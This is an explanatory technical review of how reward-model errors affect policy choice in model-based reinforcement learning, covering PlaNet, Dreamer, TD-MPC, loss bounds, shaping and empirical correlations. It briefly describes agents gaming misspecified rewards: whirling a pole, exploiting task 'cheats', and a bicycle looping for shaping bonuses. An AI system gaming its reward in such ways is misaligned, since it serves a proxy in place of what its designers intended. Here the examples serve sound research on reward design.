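# Reward prediction error and policy performance in model-based reinforcement learning

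## How a learned reward guides a model-based agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A model-free agent learns this directly from its trials. A model-based agent first learns a world model, which simulates the consequences of actions, and uses it to decide what to do. The part of the world model that predicts reward is called the reward model. The agent chooses between possible actions largely by their predicted rewards, then acts on that choice in the real environment.

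*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) explains that reward estimates that are too high lead an agent to actions that turn out badly, and estimates that are too low lead it to ignore high rewards. However, experimenters usually report reward error as one figure for a whole set of recorded steps. This figure hides where the errors lie and whether the estimates are too high or too low, so a lower figure may not mean better behaviour. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) found no consistent link between reward error and score among agents that gathered their own data. Following a predicted reward from the data to the action helps show how that can happen.

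### A small task and its terms

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated physics tasks that much of this research uses. In one of them, cart-pole swing-up, a pole is hinged to a cart that slides along a track. The pole starts out hanging down, and the agent, which can only push the cart, has to swing it up and keep it upright.

The state is everything that matters about the present moment, which here is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The action is the push on the cart, a number between −1 and 1. At every step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the pole is upright. In a sparse version of the task, the reward is exactly 0 or 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its score, the total reward, is between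 0 and 1,000.

The return is the sum of rewards that the agent tries to make large. Most agents discount it:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.997, a common setting, a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Many agents must work from camera images instead of the four numbers. This makes the reward harder to predict because the cart can roll out of view.

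### The training loop

In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built PlaNet, an agent with a simple training loop. The agent begins with five episodes of random actions and stores every image, action and reward. It then fits its world model to short sequences from this record. An encoder compresses the images seen so far into a latent state, a short list of numbers that stands in for the true state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward from the latent state. After 100 updates, the agent plays another episode, choosing actions by planning inside the model and adding a little random noise to them. It stores this episode, fits the model again and repeats the cycle.

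The reward model helps choose the agent's actions, which determine the states in the data used to train the next reward model. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this feedback loop matters by having a version of PlaNet collect all its data with random actions. Collecting data with planned actions improved performance on all six of their tasks, and the agent could not solve three of them, including cart-pole, without it. Random actions rarely bring the pole upright, so they produce few examples of high reward.

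In this online setting, the agent gathers its own data as it learns. In the offline setting, it learns from a fixed dataset collected beforehand. The same reward error can have quite different consequences in the two settings. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.5 per step whenever the cart is at the far end of the track. An online agent will tend to go there, receive no reward, and store the data that corrects the error. An offline agent gets no such data before it has to act.

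### A planner that only searches

PlaNet has no stored policy. At every decision it runs a search called the cross-entropy method, which works like this on cart-pole:

1. For each of the next 12 actions, start with a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these curves.
3. Run each sequence through the transition model and add up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way.
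4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit the bell curves to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds. Carry out the first action of the final average, look at the new image, and start again from step 1.

One decision therefore rests on 10,000 imagined sequences and something like 120,000 predicted rewards. The real environment supplies none of them.

A wrong reward affects the planner's choice only through the ranking of action sequences. The false 0.5 at the end of the track does harm if it moves a poor sequence into the best 100 or pushes a good one out. It has no effect if the order stays the same or if the end of the track is more than 12 actions away. PlaNet holds each cart-pole action for eight steps, so the search covers 96 of the 1,000 steps. The search starts afresh at each decision, so a bad ranking does not carry over to the next one, although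 the record keeps the states that the bad decision led to.

The search also limits performance, and scores can vary widely even when there is no reward error. Hafner and colleagues gave the same planner the true simulator, which makes no reward errors. It scored 850 on cart-pole swing-up, against 821 for PlaNet with its learned model, and 656 on a cheetah running task, against PlaNet's 662. Changing only the search settings, still with the true simulator, produced cheetah scores from 132 to 837.

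### A policy trained on imagined rollouts

Searching at every step is expensive, and it is blind past its horizon. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, replaced the search with two networks that learn inside the world model. Their agent, Dreamer, starts from states in its record and imagines what would follow if it acted on its current policy. One network is the policy. The other, the value function, estimates the return that the policy will collect from a given state onward. For an imagined state the agent computes estimates of the form

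$$V^k(s_t) = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v(s_{t+k}),$$

where each $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $v$ is the value function's own output. It averages these over several lengths k. It then trains the value function to match the average and the policy to make the average large.

A reward error has a more lasting effect on this agent than on PlaNet because it gets stored in the weights of the value function and the policy. The false reward of 0.5 enters the value function's targets, so the value function learns to overvalue the end of the track. At γ = 0.997, a cart that could stay there forever would seem to be worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.997), or about 167, when the true value is zero. States from which the cart can reach the end then look better too, including those many steps outside the imagined stretch, and the policy learns to head there.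 Even after the reward model improves, the value function and the policy still have to unlearn the error. In the 2019 version, the slope of the predicted reward matters too, because the agent improves its policy by following the gradient of the predicted return with respect to the actions. A reward model that is nearly right in value but slopes the wrong way can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction.

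Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, which imagines about 16 steps ahead. They found that an untrained reward model sometimes predicted large random rewards, which delayed the start of learning, so they initialised its output weights to zero. Lee and colleagues wrote that DreamerV3's value function gets its training signal exclusively through the reward model. The revised version of DreamerV3 reduces this dependence by also training the value function on real recorded rewards, at a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined ones. The stated purpose is to help where rewards are hard to predict, but the remedy is partial because the targets for the recorded stretches still use return estimates from imagination.

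### Planning with a value learned from real rewards

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, combined the two approaches in an agent called TD-MPC. It searches over short action sequences, much as PlaNet does, and scores each by

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where H is the length of the lookahead and Q estimates the return after it, given the latent state z and the action a. The formula has the same shape as Dreamer's. The difference lies in what trains the last term. TD-MPC fits Q to targets made of the reward actually recorded at a step plus Q's own estimate for the next step, and the reward model's output appears nowhere in them.

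With a lookahead of five steps and γ = 0.99, the false reward of 0.5 at the end of the track can add at most about 2.5 to a sequence's score. The value of a balanced pole, learned from real rewards, can come close to 100. The error can therefore change a close decision but cannot outweigh a large real difference, provided the record contains enough visits to the end of the track for Q to reflect the zero reward there. Without such visits, Q's values there are also unsupported by data.

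The separation is incomplete because the reward model still affects which data the agent collects. The losses for reward, value and transitions also train the same encoder, so badly fitted rewards can distort the latent states on which Q depends. Early in training, Hansen and colleagues increased the lookahead from one step to its full length, because the model's errors would dominate the plan at first.

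The design is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, counts the successor TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and *Valdi* (2026) modifies the design by replacing Q with a state-value function.

### How researchers measure reward error

The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual reward over recorded steps. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so a reward model that overestimates by 0.2 everywhere has the same error as one that underestimates by 0.2 everywhere.

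The scale on which rewards are predicted also affects which errors count most. DreamerV3 and the agent in *TD-MPC2* (2023) both learn rewards on a roughly logarithmic scale because reward sizes differ so much between tasks. On the plain scale, predicting 90 for a reward of 100 gives a squared error of 100, and predicting 0 for a reward of 1 gives a squared error of 1. DreamerV3 replaces a positive x with ln(x + 1), which changes the squared errors to about 0.01 and 0.48, so the second error becomes the larger one.

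More important still is whose data go into the average. Imagine a reward model for the sparse version of cart-pole that always predicts zero. On a record of clumsy early episodes, in which the pole is upright for 20 steps in every 1,000, its mean squared error is 0.02. On an expert's episodes, with the pole upright for 900 steps in 1,000, the same model scores 0.9. Neither figure is wrong. They weight states differently, and a policy has a weighting of its own, its occupancy. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this as

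$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),$$

which is the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. An error measured on one policy's data can say very little about the states where another policy would spend its time.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed the effect with 1,000 learned models of a cart-pole and 2,400 of a cheetah. When they measured accuracy on expert episodes, more accurate models tended to score higher, but this trend no longer held when they measured accuracy on data spread over the whole state space. They also searched for changes to the last layer of one cart-pole model that would lower its score without lowering its accuracy. The score fell from 176 to 98 while the measured accuracy rose slightly. These models predicted motion, not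 reward, so the numbers do not carry over to reward models, but the reasoning still applies because the reward loss is also an average over recorded data. There is less direct evidence on rewards. Wei and colleagues, who surveyed 46 papers on the problem, take the reward function as known in their formal set-up, and Lee and colleagues call reward prediction a largely overlooked problem.

### A wrong prediction and a wrong target

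Everything so far concerns a reward model that fails to match the recorded reward. The recorded reward can itself be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants a balanced pole but pays the agent for the speed of the pole's tip. The agent may learn to predict that payment perfectly and will whirl the pole round and round. Its prediction error is zero. The fault is reward misspecification: the proxy reward, on which the agent trains, differs from the true reward, by which people judge the result. The two faults add up:

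$$\hat r - r_{\text{true}} = (\hat r - r_{\text{proxy}}) + (r_{\text{proxy}} - r_{\text{true}}).$$

Measuring error on recorded data shows how far the learned reward is from the proxy reward, but not how far the proxy is from the intended goal. TD-MPC learns values from real rewards, but this does not protect against the second gap, because the rewards it records are the proxy. Tassa and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to write tasks that agents could solve by "cheats", and they ran learning agents against every task and revised the designs until the cheating stopped. The proxy and the intended goal are therefore close in their suite, which makes it a fairly clean place to study prediction error.

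### Reading a correlation between error and score

Studies often summarize the relation between reward error and performance with a Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. A negative value means that agents with lower error tended to score higher, as one would expect. A positive value means that agents with larger errors tended to score higher, and a value near zero means there is little or no linear relation.

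If three cart-pole agents have reward errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and scores of 800, 600 and 300, the correlation between error and score is almost exactly −1. If the errors stay the same but the scores are 990, 991 and 992, the correlation becomes 0.99, even though the scores differ by at most two points in a thousand and all three agents have effectively solved the task. Babaeizadeh and colleagues caution, about their own figures, that the correlation can mislead when every score is close to the maximum or the scores hardly vary. The correlation also does not establish causation. An agent that has learned to swing the pole up reaches states that a worse agent never sees, and if those are harder to predict, its error may be larger because it is the better agent.

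## How reward errors change which policy is chosen

A reward error changes which policy an agent chooses only if it changes how the policies rank by predicted return. In the simplest case to analyse, the agent's transition model is exact and its planner always finds the policy with the highest predicted return, so every mistake comes from the reward model.

### The loss from choosing by predicted reward

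Write $J(\pi)$ for the true discounted return of policy π and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its predicted return. A policy's return equals its average reward over its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. With exact dynamics the true and predicted returns share the same occupancy, so

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat r - r].$$

Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the one with the highest predicted return, which the agent chooses. Its loss is the true return it gives up. Adding and subtracting the two predicted returns splits the loss into three parts:

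$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher predicted return than π̂. Dropping it leaves

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat r - r] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[r - \hat r]\Big).$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same step to bound the loss in terms of errors in predicted values. Up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the loss is at most the average overestimate in the states the chosen policy visits plus the average underestimate in the states the best policy visits. If the planner misses the policy with the highest predicted return, the chosen policy's predicted return can be lower than the best policy's, and that shortfall adds to the bound.

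Overestimating the reward in states that the best policy doesn't visit won't reduce performance unless the error is large enough to make the planner choose a policy that visits them. For example, suppose a reward model wrongly predicts 0.5 per step at the end of the cart-pole track. At γ = 0.99, parking the cart there has a predicted return of about 50, while balancing the pole has one close to 100. The planner therefore still balances the pole, no matter how many recorded steps contain the error.

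An online agent can correct overestimates of reward by acting on them. Underestimates can last much longer, because the agent does not know which states the best policy would visit and may never reach them.

### A small error that fails and a large one that succeeds

Suppose an agent starts in a room where it receives a reward of 0.1 for every step it stays. A corridor leads from the room to a goal, where the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it remains. The walk takes ten steps and gives no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying in the room gives a discounted return of 10, and walking to the goal gives 90.4.

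The agent has recorded 10,000 steps, only ten of them at the goal. One reward model predicts every reward correctly except at the goal, where it predicts zero. Another overestimates every reward by 0.5.

| Reward model | Mean squared error | Predicted return of staying | Predicted return of walking | True return of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the goal | 0.001 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Adds 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 60 | 140.4 | 90.4 |

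The inequality explains why the model with 250 times the squared error leads to the right choice and the other model does not. The model that misses the goal makes no error in the room, where the chosen policy stays. It underestimates the reward by 1 at the goal, where the best policy spends 90.4% of its discounted time. The bound is therefore 0.904 / 0.01 = 90.4, while the actual loss is 80.4. The difference of 10 is the predicted advantage of staying, which the derivation dropped. For the model that adds 0.5, the average overestimate on the chosen policy is 0.5 and the average underestimate on the best policy is −0.5. These sum to zero, so the bound is zero and there is no loss.

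### When the error is small everywhere

If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε in either direction, each average in the inequality is at most ε, and

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. It can lose the full 2 if one option gives a reward of 0.51 at every step, another gives 0.49, and the model predicts 0.50 for both, because the planner may then pick the worse one. At γ = 0.997, the bound rises to 6.7 and the highest possible return to 333, so the worst loss is still 2% of the highest possible return. With exact dynamics, a longer horizon does not increase the worst-case percentage lost to a given reward error.

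A low training error does not guarantee a small ε. The model that misses the goal has a mean squared error of 0.001 but an ε of 1, which makes the uniform bound useless. The link between the two depends on how well the record covers the policies in question. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes this condition for transition errors. If a policy visits each state-action pair at most C times as often as the record does, the model's average absolute error under that policy is at most C times its average on the record. In the corridor, the goal makes up 0.1% of the record and 90.4% of the best policy's occupancy, so C is at least 904. An average error of 0.001 on the record can therefore become 0.904 under the best policy.

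A small reward error often does not reduce performance, because the best action is much better than the others. The value of an action in a state is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, and the action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. A reward error of at most ε changes the return of every policy, from every state, by at most ε/(1 − γ), so it changes each action's value by at most the same amount. In the worst case, the best action's value falls by this amount and the second-best action's value rises by it. The best action therefore cannot change in any state where the action gap is above 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example above.

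Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* explains why agents often act almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. Errors change the chosen action only where the gap between the actions' values is narrow, and there the wrong action loses little value. For tasks with two actions, Farahmand proved that if the share of states with a positive gap below t is at most proportional to $t^\zeta$, the loss is at most proportional to the largest value error raised to the power 1 + ζ. In a 500-state random walk with γ = 0.95, each round of computation multiplied the value error by γ and the loss by roughly γ to the power 1.85, so when the value error had halved, the loss had fallen to about 28% of its earlier level.

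*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) derives similar results for agents that have any finite number of actions and score each one by its predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted next state. In one of the paper's constructions, an error in this score keeps the loss above a fixed level.

The guarantee does not carry over to tasks like cart-pole, where the action is a continuous number. A push of 0.50 and a push of 0.51 have almost the same value, so no clear gap separates the best action from the others, and a small reward error can change which one is chosen. One slightly wrong push reduces the return very little, but if the reward model's errors lead to such a push at every step, the losses can add up to a noticeable amount.

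### Errors that leave the ranking alone

Some reward errors, however large, don't affect which policy is chosen because they keep all policies in the same order. If the model predicts three times the true reward everywhere, it triples every return. If it adds a constant c to every reward in an endless task, it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. Adding a constant also changes every return by the same amount when all episodes have equal length, as in the DeepMind Control Suite.

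A constant shift in the rewards can, however, change which policy is chosen when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. If the goal in the corridor task instead pays a single reward of 20 and ends the episode, walking there is worth 18.1, still more than the 10 for staying. Adding 0.5 to every reward raises the predicted return to 60 for staying but only to 23.3 for walking, because reaching the goal stops the added rewards. The agent therefore stays in the room, even though walking has the higher true return.

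A much larger family of harmless errors takes the form

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state and the potential Φ is any bounded function of the state. Adding such a term to the reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A short proof for an endless task adds up the extra rewards along any path:

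$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the starting state's potential is left. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

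The errors at single steps can be large. Let Φ be 10 on the right half of the cart-pole track and 0 on the left, with γ = 0.99. The model then overestimates the reward by 9.9 when the cart crosses to the right, underestimates it by 10 when the cart crosses back, and underestimates it by 0.1 for each step the cart remains on the right. If the cart crosses and returns on the next step, the errors add 9.9 to the discounted return and then subtract 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. An agent that plans over the whole future makes the same choices as it would without these errors, but one with a short lookahead may not.

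Extra rewards that do not cancel around a loop can make an agent prefer the loop to finishing its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at its destination. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the destination but subtracts nothing for steps back. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle gets more reward by repeating them forever than by arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Subtracting 3 for each step back makes the bonus potential-based, and the loop no longer earns a net reward. A learned reward model can cause the same problem if it overestimates the reward in one part of a loop and is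 accurate in the rest.

Shaping also explains why the shifted corridor model failed. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). The proof that shaping preserves the optimal policy requires the potential to be zero in every final state, because no later step cancels the last potential when an episode ends. A constant shift gives final states the same nonzero potential as every other state, so the proof does not apply.

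Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in an environment with known dynamics, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other through positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected value. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, proved that any other difference reverses the order of some pair of policies, even among policies very close to optimal, unless one of the reward functions gives every policy the same return. A learned reward model will almost never differ from the true reward in only these three ways, so some reversals are practically certain. The loss inequality is useful because it limits how much return can be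 lost through a reversal.

Skalse and Abate also show that the ordinary distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to how similarly they rank policies. The rewards r and 100r can be very far apart even though they rank every policy the same way, and 0.001r and −0.001r are nearly identical even though they rank policies in opposite orders. This is consistent with the uniform bound, because an agent that maximises −0.001r when the true reward is 0.001r loses little in absolute terms, though it may lose everything it could have gained. Skalse and Abate propose removing the effects of shaping and bringing both rewards to a standard scale before measuring the distance. They prove that a small distance, measured this way, is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range of possible returns.

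### When the imagined states are wrong too

A learned transition model brings in a further source of error, because the agent adds up predicted rewards for states that may never occur. The simulation identity combines the two kinds of error:

$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\,r - \hat r + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V^\pi(s')\big)\Big].$$

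Here P gives the real probabilities of the next state, P̂ gives the model's, $\hat V^\pi(s')$ is the policy's return from s′ in the model, and $d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy in the real environment. A transition error matters only if it leads to a next state with a different predicted value. If the model's dynamics are exact, only the reward term remains.

The predicted value $\hat V^\pi$ is a sum of predicted rewards over the states that the transition model predicts. A wrong reward prediction for an impossible state has no effect if the transition model is exact, but it changes $\hat V^\pi$ if the model wrongly predicts that state. Jiang cites a 2017 finding by Talvitie that models of raw images easily generate configurations that the real system can never produce. The data contain no rewards for such states, so they cannot correct the reward model there.

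The classical simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on the combined error. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr give it as

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest reward error and $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest total difference between the real and modelled next-state probabilities. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1 to the value error, and a transition error of 0.01 contributes up to 49.5. The reward model is wrong about one step at a time, but a single wrong transition can change every reward that follows.

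Lobel and Parr showed that this bound is too pessimistic for large errors, because it counts more misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. Their corrected bound, which cannot be improved, gives 33.1 for the same transition error. The chosen policy's loss can be up to twice the value error, because the derivation compares two policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated how accurate the transitions must be to guarantee that no two policies swap order with a gap of more than 1 in both true and predicted value. At γ = 0.99, the model can misplace only about 0.0001 of the next-state probability. If the transitions are exact, a reward error of 0.01 meets the same standard.

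Over a long rollout, drift in the imagined states adds to the reward model's own error. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models that predict the states of linked items, such as software tools that call one another. In their analysis, each step multiplies the existing state error by some factor L and adds a fresh one-step error. If the one-step error is 0.01 and L is 1.1, the bound on the state error reaches 0.36 after 16 steps, about the length of a DreamerV3 rollout. If L is 0.9, it stays below 0.1 however long the rollout is. Their bound on the loss adds a term for this drift, which grows with the sensitivity of the reward to the state, to a separate term for reward error,

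$$2\varepsilon_R\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

where H is the length of the rollout. The reward term levels off as H grows, but the drift term can keep growing faster than H when γ times the growth factor is above 1.

Song and Cai found in simulations that prediction errors and planning losses increased with the horizon, but their growth factor did not reliably predict which models would fail. Among networks of 50 items, the fully connected one had by far the highest estimated factor, about 225, but the lowest typical error after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. All three runs diverged on a network with a factor of about 24.

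Jiang gives another reason why results in practice can be worse than the lemma suggests. The lemma requires accurate next-state probabilities, but many agents train their models to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state. A small distance helps only if nearby states have similar values. Moving a pole by a few degrees usually changes the state's value little, but moving a robot from just before the edge of a cliff to just past it changes the value a lot.

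Training the transition model by its reward predictions does not fully solve the problem. Jiang constructed a task in which the agent lands in state A or state C with equal probability. The left action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and the right action does the reverse. A false model always predicts a third state, B, where both actions give 0.5. When both models replay recorded actions and predict the rewards, the false model has an expected squared error of 1/4 and the true model 1/2, because the true model often samples A when the real state was C. More data would not reverse this result. The true model correctly predicts a return of 1 for the policy that goes left in A and right in C, while the false model predicts only 0.5. If the agent could take a certain reward of 0.7 instead, planning with the false model would lead it to do so and receive 0.3 less than it could have, even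 though that model has the lower reward error.

### Ranking 45 policies with one world model

The simulation identity also shows how an inaccurate model can rank policies well. The error in the predicted gap between two policies' returns depends only on the difference between their average errors, so any error they share cancels. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, cheetah-run and walker-walk. For each task, they trained agents with three model-free algorithms and three random seeds per algorithm, then saved five versions from each run, for a total of 45 policies per task. They fitted a world model to 500,000 recorded transitions, ran each policy in it 128 times, and compared the predicted returns with average returns over 50 real episodes.

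Kendall's rank correlation measures agreement as the share of pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Over rollouts of 500 steps, the correlation was 0.962 on cheetah-run and 0.800 on walker-walk. Ignoring ties, the model ordered about 98% of the 990 pairs correctly on cheetah-run and about 90% on walker-walk. It reached 90% on walker-walk even though its highest predicted return was only 136.5, compared with a best real return of 171.

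Part of the explanation is that errors cancelled. For two versions of a policy from the same training run on walker-walk, the error in the predicted difference between them was about a tenth of the combined size of their separate errors. The model ranked 4.4% of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from different seeds. However, similar policies do not always share their errors. On cheetah-run, the error in the difference was about two thirds of the combined size, and errors cancelled slightly less for pairs from the same run than for unrelated pairs.

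A ranking that was good overall did not always put the best policy first. Ariq and Ahmad drew random groups of policies on walker-walk and chose the policy with the highest predicted return from each group. The average loss rose from 4.7% to 8.3% on their normalised scale as the groups grew from 8 to 32 policies, because a larger group offers more chances to select a policy whose return is overestimated. On cheetah-run, the loss was close to zero for all group sizes.

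Ten policies per task then received another 500 gradient steps of training against the fixed world model. The average real return fell by 22.4 on cheetah-run and 28.5 on walker-walk, while the average predicted return fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. In one cheetah policy, the real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9. The usual form of model exploitation, in which the predicted return rises as the real one falls, did not appear on average. However, the extra training failed to raise even the predicted return, so it was a weak test of whether a strong optimiser could exploit the model. The experiment also covers only two tasks and does not separate reward errors from transition errors. But it shows that a model can rank existing policies well and still underestimate how much real return they lose when trained further.

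## The 2020 experiment and what its correlations show

Unlike Ariq and Ahmad, Babaeizadeh and colleagues measured reward error separately, and in December 2020 they compared it with the scores of agents that plan from camera images. Their correlations are still the main direct evidence, although each one is based on only a few models.

### Five world models and one planner

The study compared five world models. The reward-only model predicts future rewards directly from recent images and planned actions. The other four also predict future images. They differ in whether they predict the next image or the next latent state, and whether they estimate the reward from the predicted image or the network's internal state. The two that matter most here are the image model, which predicts the next image and estimates the reward from it, and the latent model, PlaNet, which predicts both transitions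 and rewards in its latent state.

All five agents chose actions with PlaNet's cross-entropy search, and none learned a policy or a value function. This made the models easier to compare, but it leaves open whether the results hold for agents such as Dreamer, which store the effects of reward errors in a policy. The search drew only 128 action sequences per round instead of PlaNet's original 1,000, because most of the other models were too slow for more. Each action lasted four steps, so a 12-action plan covered 48 of an episode's 1,000 steps.

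The agents saw 64 × 64 pixel images of seven DeepMind Control tasks: making a cheetah run, making a walker walk, swinging up a pole on a cart, balancing a pole that starts upright, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with an arm, and catching a ball in a cup. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, or one million steps, in each of three runs. Babaeizadeh and colleagues tuned the models on the cheetah task and kept the same settings for the other six. They estimated that the computing took about 100,000 GPU-hours and cost about $70,000 for each of three random seeds, which helps explain why each correlation is based on so few models.

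### When every model learns from the same data

For the offline experiment, the researchers pooled the episodes that the five agents had gathered online, which gave 1.25 million training samples and 125,000 test samples per task. They trained each model on the training samples, measured its median reward error over the test episodes, and then used it to plan in the real task. A model's score is the 90th percentile of 100 episodes, averaged over three runs, so it reflects good episodes rather than typical ones.

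| Task | Correlation of reward error with score | Lowest and highest score | Score of the model with the lowest reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | −0.98 | 217–503 | 503 |
| Reacher | −0.62 | 981–999 | 994 |
| Walker walk | −0.61 | 300–731 | 552 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −0.53 | 258–685 | 413 |
| Finger spin | −0.47 | 148–373 | 373 |
| Ball in cup | 0.58 | 910–996 | 949 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.86 | 411–979 | 544 |

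The correlation is negative on five of the seven tasks, as one would expect if accurate rewards help. Babaeizadeh and colleagues conclude that when models learn from the same data, those that fit it better usually perform better. The signs of most of the correlations support this, but the individual figures are very uncertain. With five models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only the cheetah result meets that threshold. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the walker task's correlation of −0.61 runs from about −0.97 to 0.59.

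Even the correlation of −0.98 depends on a gap between two groups of models. Three models with reward errors below 0.08 scored between 490 and 503, and two with errors above 0.20 scored 217 and 282. Among the three more accurate models, the least accurate had almost twice the error of the most accurate, but their scores differed by less than one point. The models also differ in size as well as reward accuracy. The reward-only model, which had the lowest cheetah score, has about 82,000 parameters, while the others have between five and nine million.

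The researchers warn about scores near the maximum and give ball in cup as an example. Their warning also applies to the reacher, where the correlation is negative but the scores span just 18 points. It does not explain the correlation of 0.86 on cart-pole balance, where the two models with the largest reward errors scored 979 and 924 and the other three scored between 411 and 544. That correlation falls just short of significance, but the differences in score are large.

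Picking the model with the lowest reward error would have given the best score on only two of the seven tasks. The chosen model would have scored 179 points below the best on the walker, 271 below on swing-up and 435 below on balance. The study's error measure may partly explain this. It takes a median over test episodes, which hardly changes if predictions are very wrong in a few of them, and it pools episodes from five agents, which do not match the states that any one planner visits.

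### When agents gather their own data

For the online correlations, Babaeizadeh and colleagues made smaller versions of two of the models. They list six sizes of the image model, which differ in the number of filters in its video network, and nine sizes of the latent model, which differ in the number of units in its layers. They then correlated image error and reward error with the agents' final scores.

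| Task | Image model: image error | Image model: reward error | Latent model: image error | Latent model: reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| Cart-pole balance | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| Walker walk | −0.72 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| Reacher | −0.36 | 0.63 | −0.88 | 0.25 |
| Finger spin | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
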